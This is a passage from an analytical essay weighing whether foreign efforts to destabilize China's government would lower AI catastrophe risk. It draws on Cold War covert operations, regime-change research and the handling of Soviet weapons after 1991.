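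China is a one-party state with an enormous tax base, and it doesn't depend on foreign aid. Xi Jinping has concentrated a lot of power, which may have made the regime somewhat more personalist, but it still lacks the financial weakness that makes personalist rulers vulnerable. Sanctions severe enough to threaten him would also greatly harm the countries imposing them.

Sanctions can cause unrest without removing anyone from power. Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) studied how tighter sanctions affected internal conflict in Iran, controlling for economic performance and oil revenue. Civil disorder and terrorism increased but the risk of civil war did not, and they suggest that sanctions may let a foreign government destabilize a regime without setting off major violence. This is evidence that destabilization doesn't always end in civil war, though it comes from one country with strong security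 forces. Unrest can also make a government harsher. The overview finds substantial evidence that governments under sanctions increase repression, which gives them a reason to buy better AI surveillance.

### How far to trust the rates

Some covert operations may have stayed secret, perhaps especially successful ones. O'Rourke thinks this problem is small. She checked her list against the "Family Jewels", an internal CIA report on potentially incriminating activities that was declassified in 2007, and found nothing she had missed. She still couldn't confirm or rule out a few suspected operations, including a possible coup plot in Iraq in the early 1960s. Raising the covert success rate from 39 to 50 percent would require 14 undiscovered successes and no undiscovered failures.

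A more basic difficulty is deciding which cases to count. Nedal and Schramm note that researchers disagree about how much American involvement makes a coup an American operation. O'Rourke counts four campaigns in Italy, France and Japan as successes because the ruling party stayed in power, although no government fell. Leaving them out would lower the success rate from 39 to 35 percent.

The success rates for different methods are also a poor guide to which method to choose. American officials mostly used whatever method the local opposition made possible, backing coups where they could find willing officers and often arming rebels where they couldn't. Switching from arming rebels to plotting a coup would not raise the chance of success from 11 to 69 percent, because there might be no willing officers.

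The rates also don't show how many governments would have fallen without foreign interference. Poland's Solidarity movement already had more than 9 million members when the United States began secretly supporting it, and communist rule was weakening across Eastern Europe by the end of the 1980s. If a government has a 30 percent chance of falling anyway and a 39 percent chance when foreigners interfere, the interference adds only 9 percentage points.

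Finally, O'Rourke's test measures little of what an operation achieved. She counts the 1960–61 campaign against the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo as a success, although after his assassination his son took power instead of the plotters the United States had backed. Alexander Downes similarly said that the American seizure of Maduro in January 2026 might prove to be "more a decapitation of his regime than a full-scale regime change", according to Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026). About half of the governments that came to power through the covert operations O'Rourke studied later fell to violence. By her test, a coup in Beijing would count as a success if the plotters took office, even if they lost track of the country's most dangerous model weights in the process.

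## Attempts against nuclear-armed great powers

Most of the governments in O'Rourke's data have little in common with China's. The closest matches are the Soviet Union and China itself, whose governments the United States spent years trying to weaken. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, as the main campaigns against its bloc were beginning. China tested one in October 1964, while the United States was supporting guerrillas in Tibet. None of the early operations brought down a government. The Soviet Union did collapse in 1991, but historians disagree about how much American pressure contributed.

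### Agents behind the Iron Curtain

In public, American policy in the late 1940s was to contain Soviet power. Gregory Mitrovich's history *Undermining the Kremlin* argues that from 1947 officials were also trying to destabilize the Soviet bloc. O'Brien's (2001) review of the book lists four aims: to set Soviet leaders against one another, encourage liberation movements in the satellite states, divide Moscow from allies such as China and Yugoslavia, and attract defectors. The planners feared that a long stalemate would bankrupt the United States or force it to give up its democratic institutions. Mitrovich says much more about the plans than their results because most details of the operations were still secret when he wrote.

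In Rovner and colleagues' roundtable, Ryan Grauer counts eighteen failed campaigns against military rivals, all of which relied on supporting dissident groups. Fifteen began in 1949 and 1950, and thirteen of those had failed by 1956.

Albania seemed a promising place to start because it was small and Yugoslavia's break with Moscow had cut it off from the rest of the bloc. In June 1949 the CIA approved a joint project with British intelligence whose ultimate aim was to overthrow Enver Hoxha's government, beginning with a force of about 1,000 armed exiles. The CIA's *Project BGFIEND Report* (1951), an internal review, records that by December 1949 the aim had shrunk to harassing Hoxha and building a skeleton resistance for possible later use. The following spring the planners dropped the 1,000-man force. They scaled back partly because they feared that success could leave Albania in anarchy,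 and that Greece might then move in and clash with Yugoslavia. The Soviet Union might also use trouble in Albania as an excuse to attack Yugoslavia.

Between November 1950 and October 1951, the Americans sent ten teams totaling 39 men into Albania. Nine died fighting, and the Albanian authorities captured four and convicted them as spies. Thirteen escaped to Greece and six to Yugoslavia. The CIA presumed the remaining seven were still at work but had radio contact with only four. The review blamed poor recruits and leaks from the exile committee that had recommended them. It also concluded that any revolution would depend on much of the army changing sides, which leaflets and small bands of exiles were unlikely to bring about.

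The CIA shut the operation down in 1954, according to *Operation Valuable Fiend*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book that counts it among the agency's first debacles. *Anglo-American Covert Action in Albania* (2024) disputes this reputation. It argues that the campaign aimed to harass Hoxha's government rather than overthrow it, that casualties were lower than most accounts claim, and that historians have exaggerated the damage done by Kim Philby, the Soviet agent inside British intelligence. It also finds that the Americans and British misled their Albanian partners, who still thought the aim was to overthrow Hoxha. This may be a fair defence of the officers who ran the campaign, but the operation achieved very little by the standard that matters for AI, because harassing a government doesn't change who controls its laboratories.

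The CIA and British intelligence also worked inside the Soviet Union. A draft CIA history links the agency's first attempts to get through the Iron Curtain to its decision, after 1948, to cooperate with Ukrainian exiles. According to TheCollector's *CIA Covert Operations in Eastern Europe*, American aircraft dropped weapons and agents to Ukrainian nationalists, and both services helped the Forest Brothers, partisans in the Baltic states. Soviet forces had crushed these movements by the mid-to-late 1950s. O'Rourke, quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Austrian*, calls the Baltic operations "doomed to failure from the start" because Soviet security had been working against the resistance since 1945. In Poland, the secret police secretly controlled WiN, the underground group that the CIA was supplying, and revealed the deception in December 1952.

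These operations may have been more useful for spying. Cacciatore (2018), in *Their Need Was Great*, uses records that the United States declassified under a 1998 law on Nazi war crimes. He argues that exile agents gathered a significant amount of intelligence and that policymakers valued it, although he admits that individual reports are very hard to trace to particular decisions. This may be the better precedent for AI, because a government worried about a rival's laboratories badly needs information about them and can seek it without trying to start an uprising.

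The United States gave up mainly because the Soviet Union became too dangerous. According to O'Brien, the first Soviet atomic bomb led American planners to reconsider their strategy, and the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in 1953, led them to seek compromises that in effect accepted Soviet security interests as legitimate. Despite its talk of "liberation", the United States did not intervene when Soviet tanks crushed the 1956 Hungarian uprising against Soviet control.

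### Operations against China

The CIA ran two programmes against the new Communist government in Beijing. One supported the Nationalists, who had fled to Taiwan. The other looked for a "Third Force" of Chinese who opposed both sides. Dujmović (2020), in *Covert Action to Promote Democracy in China during the Cold War*, describes this second programme as a lesson in "how not to run covert action". He is a former CIA historian who once planned to write its classified history.

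The programme's political wing, based in Hong Kong, cost less than $350,000 over three years. It published journals in print runs of 2,000, and most copies never left the city. The military wing trained hundreds of Chinese agents in Japan, Okinawa and Saipan. The historian Roger Jeans, whose book Dujmović reviews, found only about half a dozen missions into China, and all of them failed. The first, a team of four, parachuted into southern China in April 1952, and the CIA never heard from them again. That November the Chinese shot down a plane on another mission and captured two CIA officers, Richard Fecteau and John Downey, who spent about 20 years in prison.

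The planners had taken the wrong lesson from the Second World War. American agents had done well in Burma, France and occupied China, where people wanted to be rid of a foreign invader. But after 1949 most Chinese saw the Communists as a home-grown movement that had fought the invaders. The Americans also believed what exiles told them. One former general claimed to be in touch with half a million guerrillas in southern China, and American intelligence estimated that there were 600,000 to 700,000 anti-communist fighters on the mainland. Dujmović calls the exiles' claims "pure fantasy". Even after the CIA knew that some of the claims were false, it kept the operations going under pressure from the State Department and the Pentagon. The end of the Korean War in 1953 removed the main reason for the operations, which was to distract Chinese troops from Korea.

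The CIA had too few officers who knew China well, and they were badly overworked. When the agency wanted refugees from Manchuria for missions in the north-east, it got southern Chinese who were keen to work for Americans, and it apparently couldn't tell the difference. "Phase 0", published anonymously in Hudson's *China after Communism*, calls for American agencies to build "surrogate networks" in China today. Those agencies would also have to rely on exiles and volunteers with good reasons to exaggerate, and Chinese security services are far better equipped than they were in 1952.

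The Tibetan operation lasted longer. The CIA parachuted a few trained exiles into Tibet in 1957 and began dropping weapons to rebels the next year. In 1959 Chinese counterattacks broke the resistance, and the Dalai Lama fled to India. The programme continued, and US Foreign Policy Perspective's *China (target: Tibet) 1958–74* describes how officials found a new goal for it whenever someone pointed out that it was failing militarily. By 1964 the goal was to keep the idea of an autonomous Tibet alive and build a capacity for resistance in case something changed in China. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Special Group*, from January of that year, gives the cost of supporting 2,100 guerrillas in Nepal as $500,000. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Gave Aid to Tibetan Exiles in ‘60s, Files Show* reports that the whole programme, including a subsidy to the Dalai Lama, cost $1,735,000 a year.

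After October 1964 this was an operation against a nuclear-armed China, which makes it the nearest precedent for what some advocates want now. It didn't lead to a war, but it was far too small to threaten the government in Beijing. In 1971 the White House accepted a CIA recommendation to reduce the guerrilla force from about 1,800 men to 300. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that President Nixon, his advisers and the CIA all considered the operation an unsuccessful irritant, unlikely to influence Chinese policy except by getting in the way of better relations. Nixon wanted better relations more than the small gain from annoying Beijing. An American president who wanted a deal with China on AI would face the same choice between undermining its government and improving relations with it.

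### Aid to Solidarity

Poland in the 1980s is the strongest example for those who think destabilization can work. General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981 and jailed the leaders of Solidarity, the independent trade union. The United States responded with sanctions, and from 1983 the CIA secretly supported the underground movement. The CIA programme cost about $20 million, according to the Polish political scientist Tomasz Kozłowski, who reviewed Seth Jones's book about it, *A Covert Action*. The National Endowment for Democracy, which distributes money from Congress, gave about $9 million more, as well as there being contributions from Western trade unions and private donors.

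None of the CIA's aid was lethal. In 1983 the agency spent about $2 million, including $600,000 on communications equipment, $300,000 on printing materials and $100,000 on the families of prisoners. Much of the equipment came through Sweden in containers with labels like "tractor parts" and "fish products". One refrigerated truck had a hidden compartment that could hold ten offset printers. *What Putin Misunderstands about American Power* (Domber, 2014) describes one émigré in Paris who sent cash with trusted couriers, usually about $500 at a time.

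The Americans had very little control over how Poles used the aid. The CIA sent its money through front organizations so that even Solidarity wouldn't know the source. The head of the American embassy barred CIA officers from meeting the union's leaders, since exposure would have made the leaders look like foreign agents. Activists in Poland decided whether to pay workers who had lost their jobs, buy computers for underground editors or copy banned films onto video cassettes. American officials wanted the programme to keep Solidarity organized, help it reach the public and put some pressure on the government to ease its repression, but they did not expect it to overthrow Jaruzelski.

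By that standard it probably worked. Domber, a historian who has worked in Polish and American archives, thinks American money created a class of professional dissidents who could publish and organize full time, but he rejects the idea that it toppled the system. The Wilson Center's *Empowering Revolution*, which introduces a talk by Domber, notes that triumphalist histories treat Poland as a central example of Ronald Reagan's success in undermining communism. Jaruzelski opened negotiations in 1988 because he feared that more strikes would bring the country to collapse, and he needed the opposition's help to push through painful economic reforms. Solidarity's leaders were powerful because ordinary Poles believed in them, and in the elections of June 1989 Solidarity won all but one of the seats it could contest.

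When the United States tried to steer events in 1989, it tried to calm them. The ambassador advised Solidarity's members of parliament on how to get Jaruzelski, their former jailer, elected president with as few of their votes as possible. President George H. W. Bush visited in July and made a point of supporting Jaruzelski. For a few months, Poland had a Solidarity-led government, a Communist president, and Communists in charge of defence and internal affairs. This is about as close as any case comes to the orderly succession that optimists hope for, and it required both American money and restraint.

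The CIA also smuggled up to 10 million books into the Soviet bloc between 1956 and 1991. Robarge (2025), the agency's chief historian, says in *The CIA Book Club* that the programme's managers insisted from the beginning that it should promote peaceful change and not set off uprisings. He considers it one of the CIA's most underrated achievements, and cites thousands of replies from readers and the effort that communist governments put into intercepting the books. This shows that people wanted the books and that officials feared them, but it is much weaker evidence that reading them brought down a government.

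A similar programme in China would lack the main thing that made this one useful, a movement like Solidarity, which the Communist Party has been careful to prevent. Poland's rulers had also depended on the threat of a Soviet invasion, which had largely disappeared by 1989, while the Chinese party does not rely on a foreign protector.

### Why the Soviet Union collapsed

The Cold War ended, communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union broke up, all within about three years. People often treat these as one event with one cause. *New Histories of the End of the Cold War* (Kalinovsky 2018) sorts the main English-language explanations for the end of the Cold War into five groups by what they emphasize: American initiative, Soviet leaders, European politics, long-term economic problems, and activism across borders. Someone who wants to put pressure on China would draw different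 lessons from each.

Some historians think Reagan forced the Soviet Union to reform by challenging it in Afghanistan and elsewhere. Pottinger and Gallagher's call for victory over China relies on this version of history. Other historians who emphasize American initiative credit Reagan's flexibility and his willingness to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. James Graham Wilson, one of the historians Kalinovsky discusses, finds that neither government had a master plan. In his account, Reagan looked for a way to work with Moscow from early in his presidency, partly because he was afraid of nuclear weapons. On this reading, a president following Reagan's example would need to negotiate as well as confront.

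A second group thinks that Gorbachev and his colleagues ended the confrontation because they sincerely wanted to remove the danger of nuclear war. If so, the outcome depended heavily on who was in charge, and outsiders could help mostly by making it safe for a reformer to take risks. China's leaders have studied this example and concluded that the Soviet party should have resisted. Xi Jinping reportedly told officials in 2012 that nobody in it had been man enough to do so. The Chinese party therefore has strong reason to keep anyone like Gorbachev out of its top leadership.

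The economic explanation is that socialist governments borrowed heavily from Western Europe to modernize their economies and ended up dependent on their adversaries. This suggests that lending and trade gave the West leverage that isolation would not have. China can't be pressured in this way, because it lends more to the world than it borrows. Its need for foreign chips is a closer parallel, but export controls encourage China to end that dependence. Economic decline is also slow. The Soviet economy had been in trouble since the 1970s.

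The histories that emphasize European politics and activism have the Helsinki Accords of 1975 in common. The Soviet Union signed the accords because they recognized the existing borders in Europe, and it didn't take the human rights sections very seriously. Activists then used those sections to monitor and embarrass communist governments, with help from organizations abroad. Moscow accepted the human rights sections because they came with recognition of borders that made it feel more secure, so the case is evidence for combining reassurance with support for dissidents. The same approach probably wouldn't work as well on China, because Chinese officials know how it turned out for the Soviet Union.

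The breakup of the Soviet Union owed a lot to nationalism in its fifteen republics. Campbell (2020) recounts in *Are We Doing Enough?* how a group of American officials tried to weaken the Soviet Union between 1977 and 1984 by exploiting unrest among its nationalities. But when the union was breaking up, Washington tried to slow the process. In August 1991 President Bush warned Ukrainians in Kyiv against "suicidal nationalism". Four months later more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. Like his support for Jaruzelski, Bush's warning shows how nervous a government can become when its rival starts to collapse.

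China is much less vulnerable to this kind of breakup. Russians were only about half of the Soviet population, while Han Chinese are more than 90 percent of China's. Encouraging separatism in Tibet or Xinjiang would therefore probably not bring down the government, and it could easily worsen the repression there. If it did work, a nuclear-armed state would break apart.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and the evidence best supports a modest role for American pressure. It made the Soviet empire more expensive to maintain and helped dissidents survive until conditions changed, but people inside the Soviet bloc made the decisions that ended communist rule. Even if Reagan deserves most of the credit, the collapse came a decade after he took office and more than four decades after the United States began trying to undermine the bloc.

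AI leaves much less time than that. The Soviet Union was a rival of the United States for 44 years, from 1947 to 1991, and the Communist Party has governed China for 77 years. One collapse in those 121 years gives a rough rate of 0.8 percent a year, or 2.5 percent over three years. If a determined policy of pressure made collapse five times as likely, the chance over three years would be only about 12 percent. Two countries are far too few for a reliable estimate, and for much of that time the United States wasn't trying to weaken China. But the result is close to the 10 percent success rate O'Rourke found for attempts against Soviet allies.

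### What keeps these governments in power

The Soviet and Chinese governments came out of violent revolutions, which may explain why they lasted so long. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that revolutionaries who try to transform a society make powerful enemies at home and abroad. Some revolutionary governments lose the wars that follow, but those that survive are much stronger afterward. Their leaders stick together because they have fought together, the party has built the army and controls it, and the fighting has destroyed the landowners, churches or old elites who might have organized an opposition.

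This makes the usual ways of overthrowing a government much harder. A coup needs officers who see themselves as separate from the ruling party, and an armed rebellion needs somewhere to organize. A foreign sponsor needs what O'Rourke calls a plausible alternative government, which the CIA tried to create with its Third Force.

Levitsky and Way also think the advantage fades as the revolutionary generation dies. By the time Gorbachev took over, nobody who had made the Russian Revolution was left to hold the Soviet leadership together. In China in 1989, Deng Xiaoping and other veterans of the Chinese revolution were still alive, and they ordered the army to crush the protests in Beijing. That generation has now gone too, so the party may be more fragile than it was in 1989, although Xi has had more than a decade to promote people loyal to him. Outsiders can't easily tell, because such a government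 can look equally solid whether or not its generals would obey an order to shoot.

Nuclear weapons also protect a great power by making attempts to overthrow its government more dangerous. The overt operations that worked in the Cold War were all against small countries that could not strike back. No state has ever invaded a nuclear-armed country to replace its government. The journalist Stephen Kinzer thinks President Eisenhower liked covert action so much partly because the danger of nuclear war had made open invasion almost unthinkable. Grauer writes that a failed or exposed covert operation against a Soviet ally could create many of the same dangers as an overt one. American officials understood this even in the case of Albania, and the State Department warned in a 1951 paper against upsetting "the delicate balance between peace and war".

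An intervener who wants to bring down the Chinese government therefore can't invade. China also has no election to swing and probably few officers willing to stage a coup. The remaining option is to support dissidents, but supporting armed dissidents rarely worked, even in countries much weaker than China.

Nuclear weapons deter foreign armies, but they did not help Soviet leaders against striking workers or republics that wanted to leave. If the Chinese government falls, it will most likely be because Chinese citizens or officials have turned against it. Foreigners could then make a small difference, as they did in Poland.

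### How AI changes the odds

The best evidence that AI helps rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched reports of local unrest with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and fewer protests followed. Something else might have reduced the protests, so the economists also looked at the weather. Weather that normally brings out protesters had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

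They also found that companies with these government contracts later developed more new products, including ones for commercial customers. A foreign campaign that stirs up protests without toppling the government could therefore increase demand for surveillance and strengthen the rival's AI industry, which would raise *F*, the risk after a failed attempt.

Surveillance doesn't prevent every protest, though. China is one of the most heavily monitored countries in the world, but in November 2022 people in several of its cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions. The police traced many of them, reportedly with the help of phone data, but the government still gave way and abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. AI also hasn't replaced the soldiers and police who would have to put down a larger revolt, so the kind of entrenchment that Forethought describes has not happened yet.

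AI would make an operation like the one in Poland harder to hide. Couriers carrying $500 and trucks with false walls got through because Polish officials couldn't search everything or follow everyone, though police were catching more and more couriers by 1985. Software that compares travel records, payments, phone locations and customs forms could pick out a smuggling network much sooner. Modern police may also be able to track a resistance cell through its members' phones, without the informer that the Soviet police needed.

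On the other side, AI makes persuasion easier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make its claims less accurate. *Generative Propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a real propaganda website with links to Russia. After the site began using AI to write its articles, it published more of them on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as before.

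These results fall far short of showing that AI could start a revolution. The British volunteers had agreed to talk to a chatbot and faced no punishment for changing their minds. A foreign AI would first have to get past Chinese censorship, and the Communist Party can use similar systems on a population it already reaches every day. Changing opinions may not be the main obstacle either. Many Poles despised their government long before 1989, but they needed confidence that others would act with them and that the army or the Soviet Union would not crush them. A private conversation with a chatbot can't provide much of that confidence, although AI could help organizers coordinate if they could communicate securely.

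Foreign agencies may find it easier to turn officials against one another than to win over the public. In the Albanian operation, the CIA sent prominent Communists letters on Swiss bank notepaper about nonexistent accounts, so that the secret police would suspect them of hiding money abroad. AI could now forge thousands of mutually consistent messages, recordings and payment records and aim them at the software a government uses to look for disloyalty. Such a campaign might well set off a purge, but the intervener couldn't control whom the party purged. The victims might include the scientists urging caution about AI or the officials guarding the model weights.

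## Civil war and control of dangerous technology

A civil war could scatter nearly all of the people who guard a country's most dangerous AI systems, while a purge set off by forged evidence might remove a few. Researchers have enough cases to estimate roughly *c*, the chance in the earlier formula that a successful attempt leads to civil war. Several heavily armed states have broken down since 1991, and what happened to their weapons and scientists is the best guide to what might happen to an AI programme.

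### What followed 120 regime changes

The 120 cases in Downes's study involved 153 interveners because states sometimes acted together. According to Swanson's *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure* (2022), the most active were the United States, with 33 cases, Britain and the Soviet Union, with 16 each, Prussia or Germany, with 14, and France, with 11. Guatemala took part in eight, more than Austria. Foreigners removed the leader of Honduras eight times, of Afghanistan six times, and of Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic five times each. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a few small states whose leaders were removed repeatedly.

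In a 2011 essay excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, Downes wrote that more than 40 percent of states have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars worldwide between 1945 and 1999, or about 1.9 percent per country per year. At that rate, an average country has about an 18 percent chance of a new civil war in any ten years, which is less than half Downes's figure. This comparison is crude, because Downes covers a much longer period and many of the countries he counts were already poor or unstable.

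Covert operations have a similar record. A literature review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, cites O'Rourke's finding that a civil war followed within ten years in roughly 40 percent of covert Cold War cases. In more than 55 percent, the target's government carried out a mass killing in that time. One of the worst cases was Congo, where more than 100,000 people died in the war that followed the American campaign against Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba in 1960. O'Rourke's finding doesn't independently confirm Downes's figure, since their lists share many American operations.

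The risk of civil war also depends on what the intervener puts in the old leader's place. Most interveners install a new leader and leave the institutions in place. According to Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), a review of Downes's book, this kind of regime change is the most likely to end in civil war. Some interveners also build new institutions, as the Allies did in West Germany and Japan. Others restore a government that someone else recently overthrew, as Allied armies did in Belgium in 1944 when they brought its government back from exile.

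Good Authority, a website run by political scientists, discussed an early version of the study in 2011. In that version, Downes found a clear increase in civil war when interveners installed a new leader rather than restoring an old one. A restored government already has supporters, and officials used to taking its orders, which probably helps. Nobody could restore a previous government in Beijing, where the Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so a foreign-backed successor would have to be new.

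### Why civil war follows

Downes calls his first explanation military disintegration. An army that suffers a crushing defeat may break up instead of surrendering, and thousands of soldiers then take their weapons home or into the hills. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and quickly beat the Khmer Rouge in conventional battles. But Pol Pot and many of his fighters escaped to the jungle near the Thai and Laotian borders and fought Heng Samrin's new government for a decade.

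In Iraq, the American occupation chief Paul Bremer formally disbanded the army in May 2003, and many people regard this as the biggest mistake of the war. Downes agrees that it made things worse but notes that the army had already fallen apart during the invasion. Bremer had no working army to keep, though he could perhaps have called the soldiers back and paid them.

Downes thinks regime change inherently causes problems that more money or better planning can't fully remove. The Hudson Institute's plans for China after a Communist collapse include shrinking an army that now has about two million members, which would leave many soldiers looking for work just as a new government was trying to establish itself.

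Downes's second explanation is that an imposed ruler has to please both the foreign power that installed him and the people he governs. He calls this the problem of competing principals. In Guatemala, the rulers who followed the American-backed coup of 1954 reversed a popular land reform. President Ydígoras Fuentes later let the CIA train Cuban exiles in the country, which angered many of his own officers. A rebellion in November 1960 began a conflict that lasted more than 30 years and killed about 200,000 people. A Chinese leader whom Washington had helped into office could face the same problem over AI. Dismantling the country's best laboratories would please the Americans, but many Chinese would see it as a national humiliation.

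Violence can also come from the new rulers. After a Romanian invasion brought down Hungary's Communist government in 1919, Miklós Horthy's forces killed roughly 5,000 people they took to be Communists or sympathizers. A new government with access to the old one's surveillance records could find suspected opponents much faster.

Peic and Reiter, in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, offer a different explanation based on "infrastructural power", a government's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. They found that regime change almost never caused a civil war unless it came out of a war between states and the intervener changed the target's institutions as well as its leader. Even when both conditions were met, civil war did not always follow.

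Reiter (2011) writes in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* that regime change after an interstate war makes civil war eight times as likely. If the ordinary risk is 2 percent a year, it rises to 16 percent a year, or about 58 percent over five years. Bombing wrecks the capital and the power stations, and the victors jail or ban the officials who know how to run them. In Iraq, the occupiers dismissed members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs, and losing their expertise disrupted electricity and clean water supplies, which helped the insurgents win support. Reiter also blames foreign troops for provoking resistance, although he and Peic could not confirm statistically that an occupation made civil war more likely.

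Peic and Reiter's result is hard to reconcile with Downes's finding that replacing only the leader is the most dangerous choice. Some of the difference may arise because Peic and Reiter look at the five years after a regime change, while Downes looks at ten. Guatemala's rebellion began more than six years after the coup, so only Downes's period includes it. Peic and Reiter also leave out some very small states. Their result is somewhat fragile, because the link with institutional change was no longer statistically significant when they used another measure of it. The safest conclusion is that a lost war combined with a broken state is very dangerous, and that avoiding a war reduces the risk without removing it.

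Backing one side in a fight inside the target country can lead to civil war and draw in other powers. Vadlamannati and de Soysa estimate that CIA support for local proxies in the Cold War raised the risk of civil war, but they also find that CIA and KGB support tended to make such wars shorter than others, such as ethnic wars. In Syria, according to *Any attempt at regime change is likely to repeat past mistakes* (2026), foreign arms for Bashar al-Assad's opponents brought in Iran, Hizbullah and Russia on his side. He stayed in power for more than a decade afterwards, until December 2024.

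### Whether the wars would have happened anyway

The countries in these studies were often unstable before foreign governments intervened. Downes addresses this selection effect partly by matching them with countries that had no regime change but were similar in region, wealth and level of democracy. He still finds that regime change raises the risk of civil war, especially in poor or ethnically divided countries. Good Authority notes that matching can't correct for unmeasured differences. A split in the army that only foreign spies know about could lead to both an intervention and a civil war.

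He also compares regime changes that succeeded with attempts that failed. This comparison is useful because interveners chose both groups of countries as targets, but it isn't a clean experiment, since governments that fall may be weaker than those that survive. Failed attempts can also cause civil wars, as Downes and O'Rourke point out, so the comparison understates the danger of attempting regime change.

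The political scientist James Lee Ray writes in a review of the book that Downes should not have controlled for "intervening variables", meaning things that regime change itself may alter. If an invasion ruins the economy and the poverty then leads to civil war, an analysis that compares only equally poor countries would miss this part of the damage. This mistake could make regime change look too safe, which is the opposite of the bias that unmeasured trouble in the target would cause.

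In Libya, rebels were already fighting Muammar Gaddafi when NATO began bombing in March 2011, but data that record only the year can't show whether the rebellion or the intervention came first. According to Good Authority, the bombing probably prolonged the war by preventing a quick victory for Gaddafi. A quick victory might also have led to a massacre in Benghazi, so a shorter war would not necessarily have been better for the people there.

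A reply to Downes in Boston Review argues more broadly that showing regime change often turns out badly is not enough, because leaving the old government in place might be worse. This is right, and the formula allows for it. A civil war that would have broken out anyway is part of *L*, the risk of leaving the government alone, so only the additional chance of war counts against the attempt.

Downes's 40 percent is therefore only a starting point for China. Nobody is likely to invade a nuclear power, so the most damaging condition in Peic and Reiter's data would probably be absent. China is also richer and less ethnically divided than many of the targets. But the Communist Party runs the courts, the ministries and the biggest state companies, and the army formally belongs to the party, so the state could break down if the party fell. China split among rival warlords within a few years of the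 last emperor's abdication in 1912.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much *c* matters. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 12 percent if outsiders leave the government alone, 5 percent after an orderly succession and 30 percent after a civil war. If *c* is 10 percent, a successful attempt lowers the risk from 12 percent to 7.5 percent. If *c* is 40 percent, it raises the risk to 15 percent. With these numbers, even a successful attempt reduces the risk only if *c* is below 28 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 30 percent figure, which in turn depends on what happens to dangerous technology during a civil war.

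### Soviet weapons after 1991

The Soviet Union had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in December 1991. Most were in Russia, but Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, meant for distant targets such as American cities, while Kazakhstan had about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. Thousands of smaller tactical warheads, which would have been easier to steal, were also outside Russia. Moscow brought back all the tactical warheads by May 1992. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. The retired general Alexander Lebed claimed in 1997 that Russia had lost track of many suitcase-sized bombs, but nobody has confirmed that any warhead went missing.

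This succeeded mainly because the army didn't disintegrate. A special directorate of the defence ministry looked after the warheads, and its officers kept obeying Moscow through months of late or missing pay. Political struggles ended the Soviet Union, but no foreign army had destroyed its chain of command. Leaders of the new republics were willing to give up the warheads in return for recognition, money and promises about their borders. Wars broke out in places such as Tajikistan and the Caucasus, but not between the four republics that had inherited strategic weapons.

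Uranium and plutonium were harder to protect than warheads because guards couldn't count them. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a little at a time. The institute expected to lose a small amount in processing, so nobody noticed, and the police caught him only by chance. In 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That same year American crews flew about 600 kilograms of it, enough for more than twenty bombs, out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's agreement.

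The germ-weapons programme was an even harder problem. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed some 30,000 people. The programme broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, and Western governments didn't grasp its size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. One of its factories, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year. The United States later paid to dismantle the factory. But a single vial of a living germ is enough to grow more, and Russia has never let foreigners inspect its main military germ laboratories.

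Weapons scientists were even harder to track than pathogens. In 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile engineers at a Moscow airport from leaving for North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 study and found that about a fifth would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go.

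Much of the money for this work came through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress created in late 1991 and named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By 2012 it had cost roughly $8 billion and had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles, 33 missile submarines and 155 bombers. Russia had already promised to eliminate many of these weapons under arms-control treaties, so the programme shouldn't get all the credit. But it paid for work that Russia could barely afford, and Reiter thinks it had considerable success in securing nuclear material.

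The programme also depended on Russia's permission. Russian officers let Americans into their bases because the two governments were then on good terms, and Moscow ended most of the arrangement in 2013 as relations worsened. A foreign government that had just helped bring down the Chinese Communist Party would probably have more difficulty getting into Chinese laboratories.

### Iraq and Libya

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction, but it failed to guard the country's best-known nuclear site. Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, held about 500 tonnes of unenriched uranium and nearly 2 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium. Iraqi guards fled as American troops approached, and looters arrived soon afterwards. Local people emptied uranium onto the ground and took the barrels home to store water. International inspectors returned in June and found almost all the uranium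 still there. None of it was suitable for a bomb without much more work.

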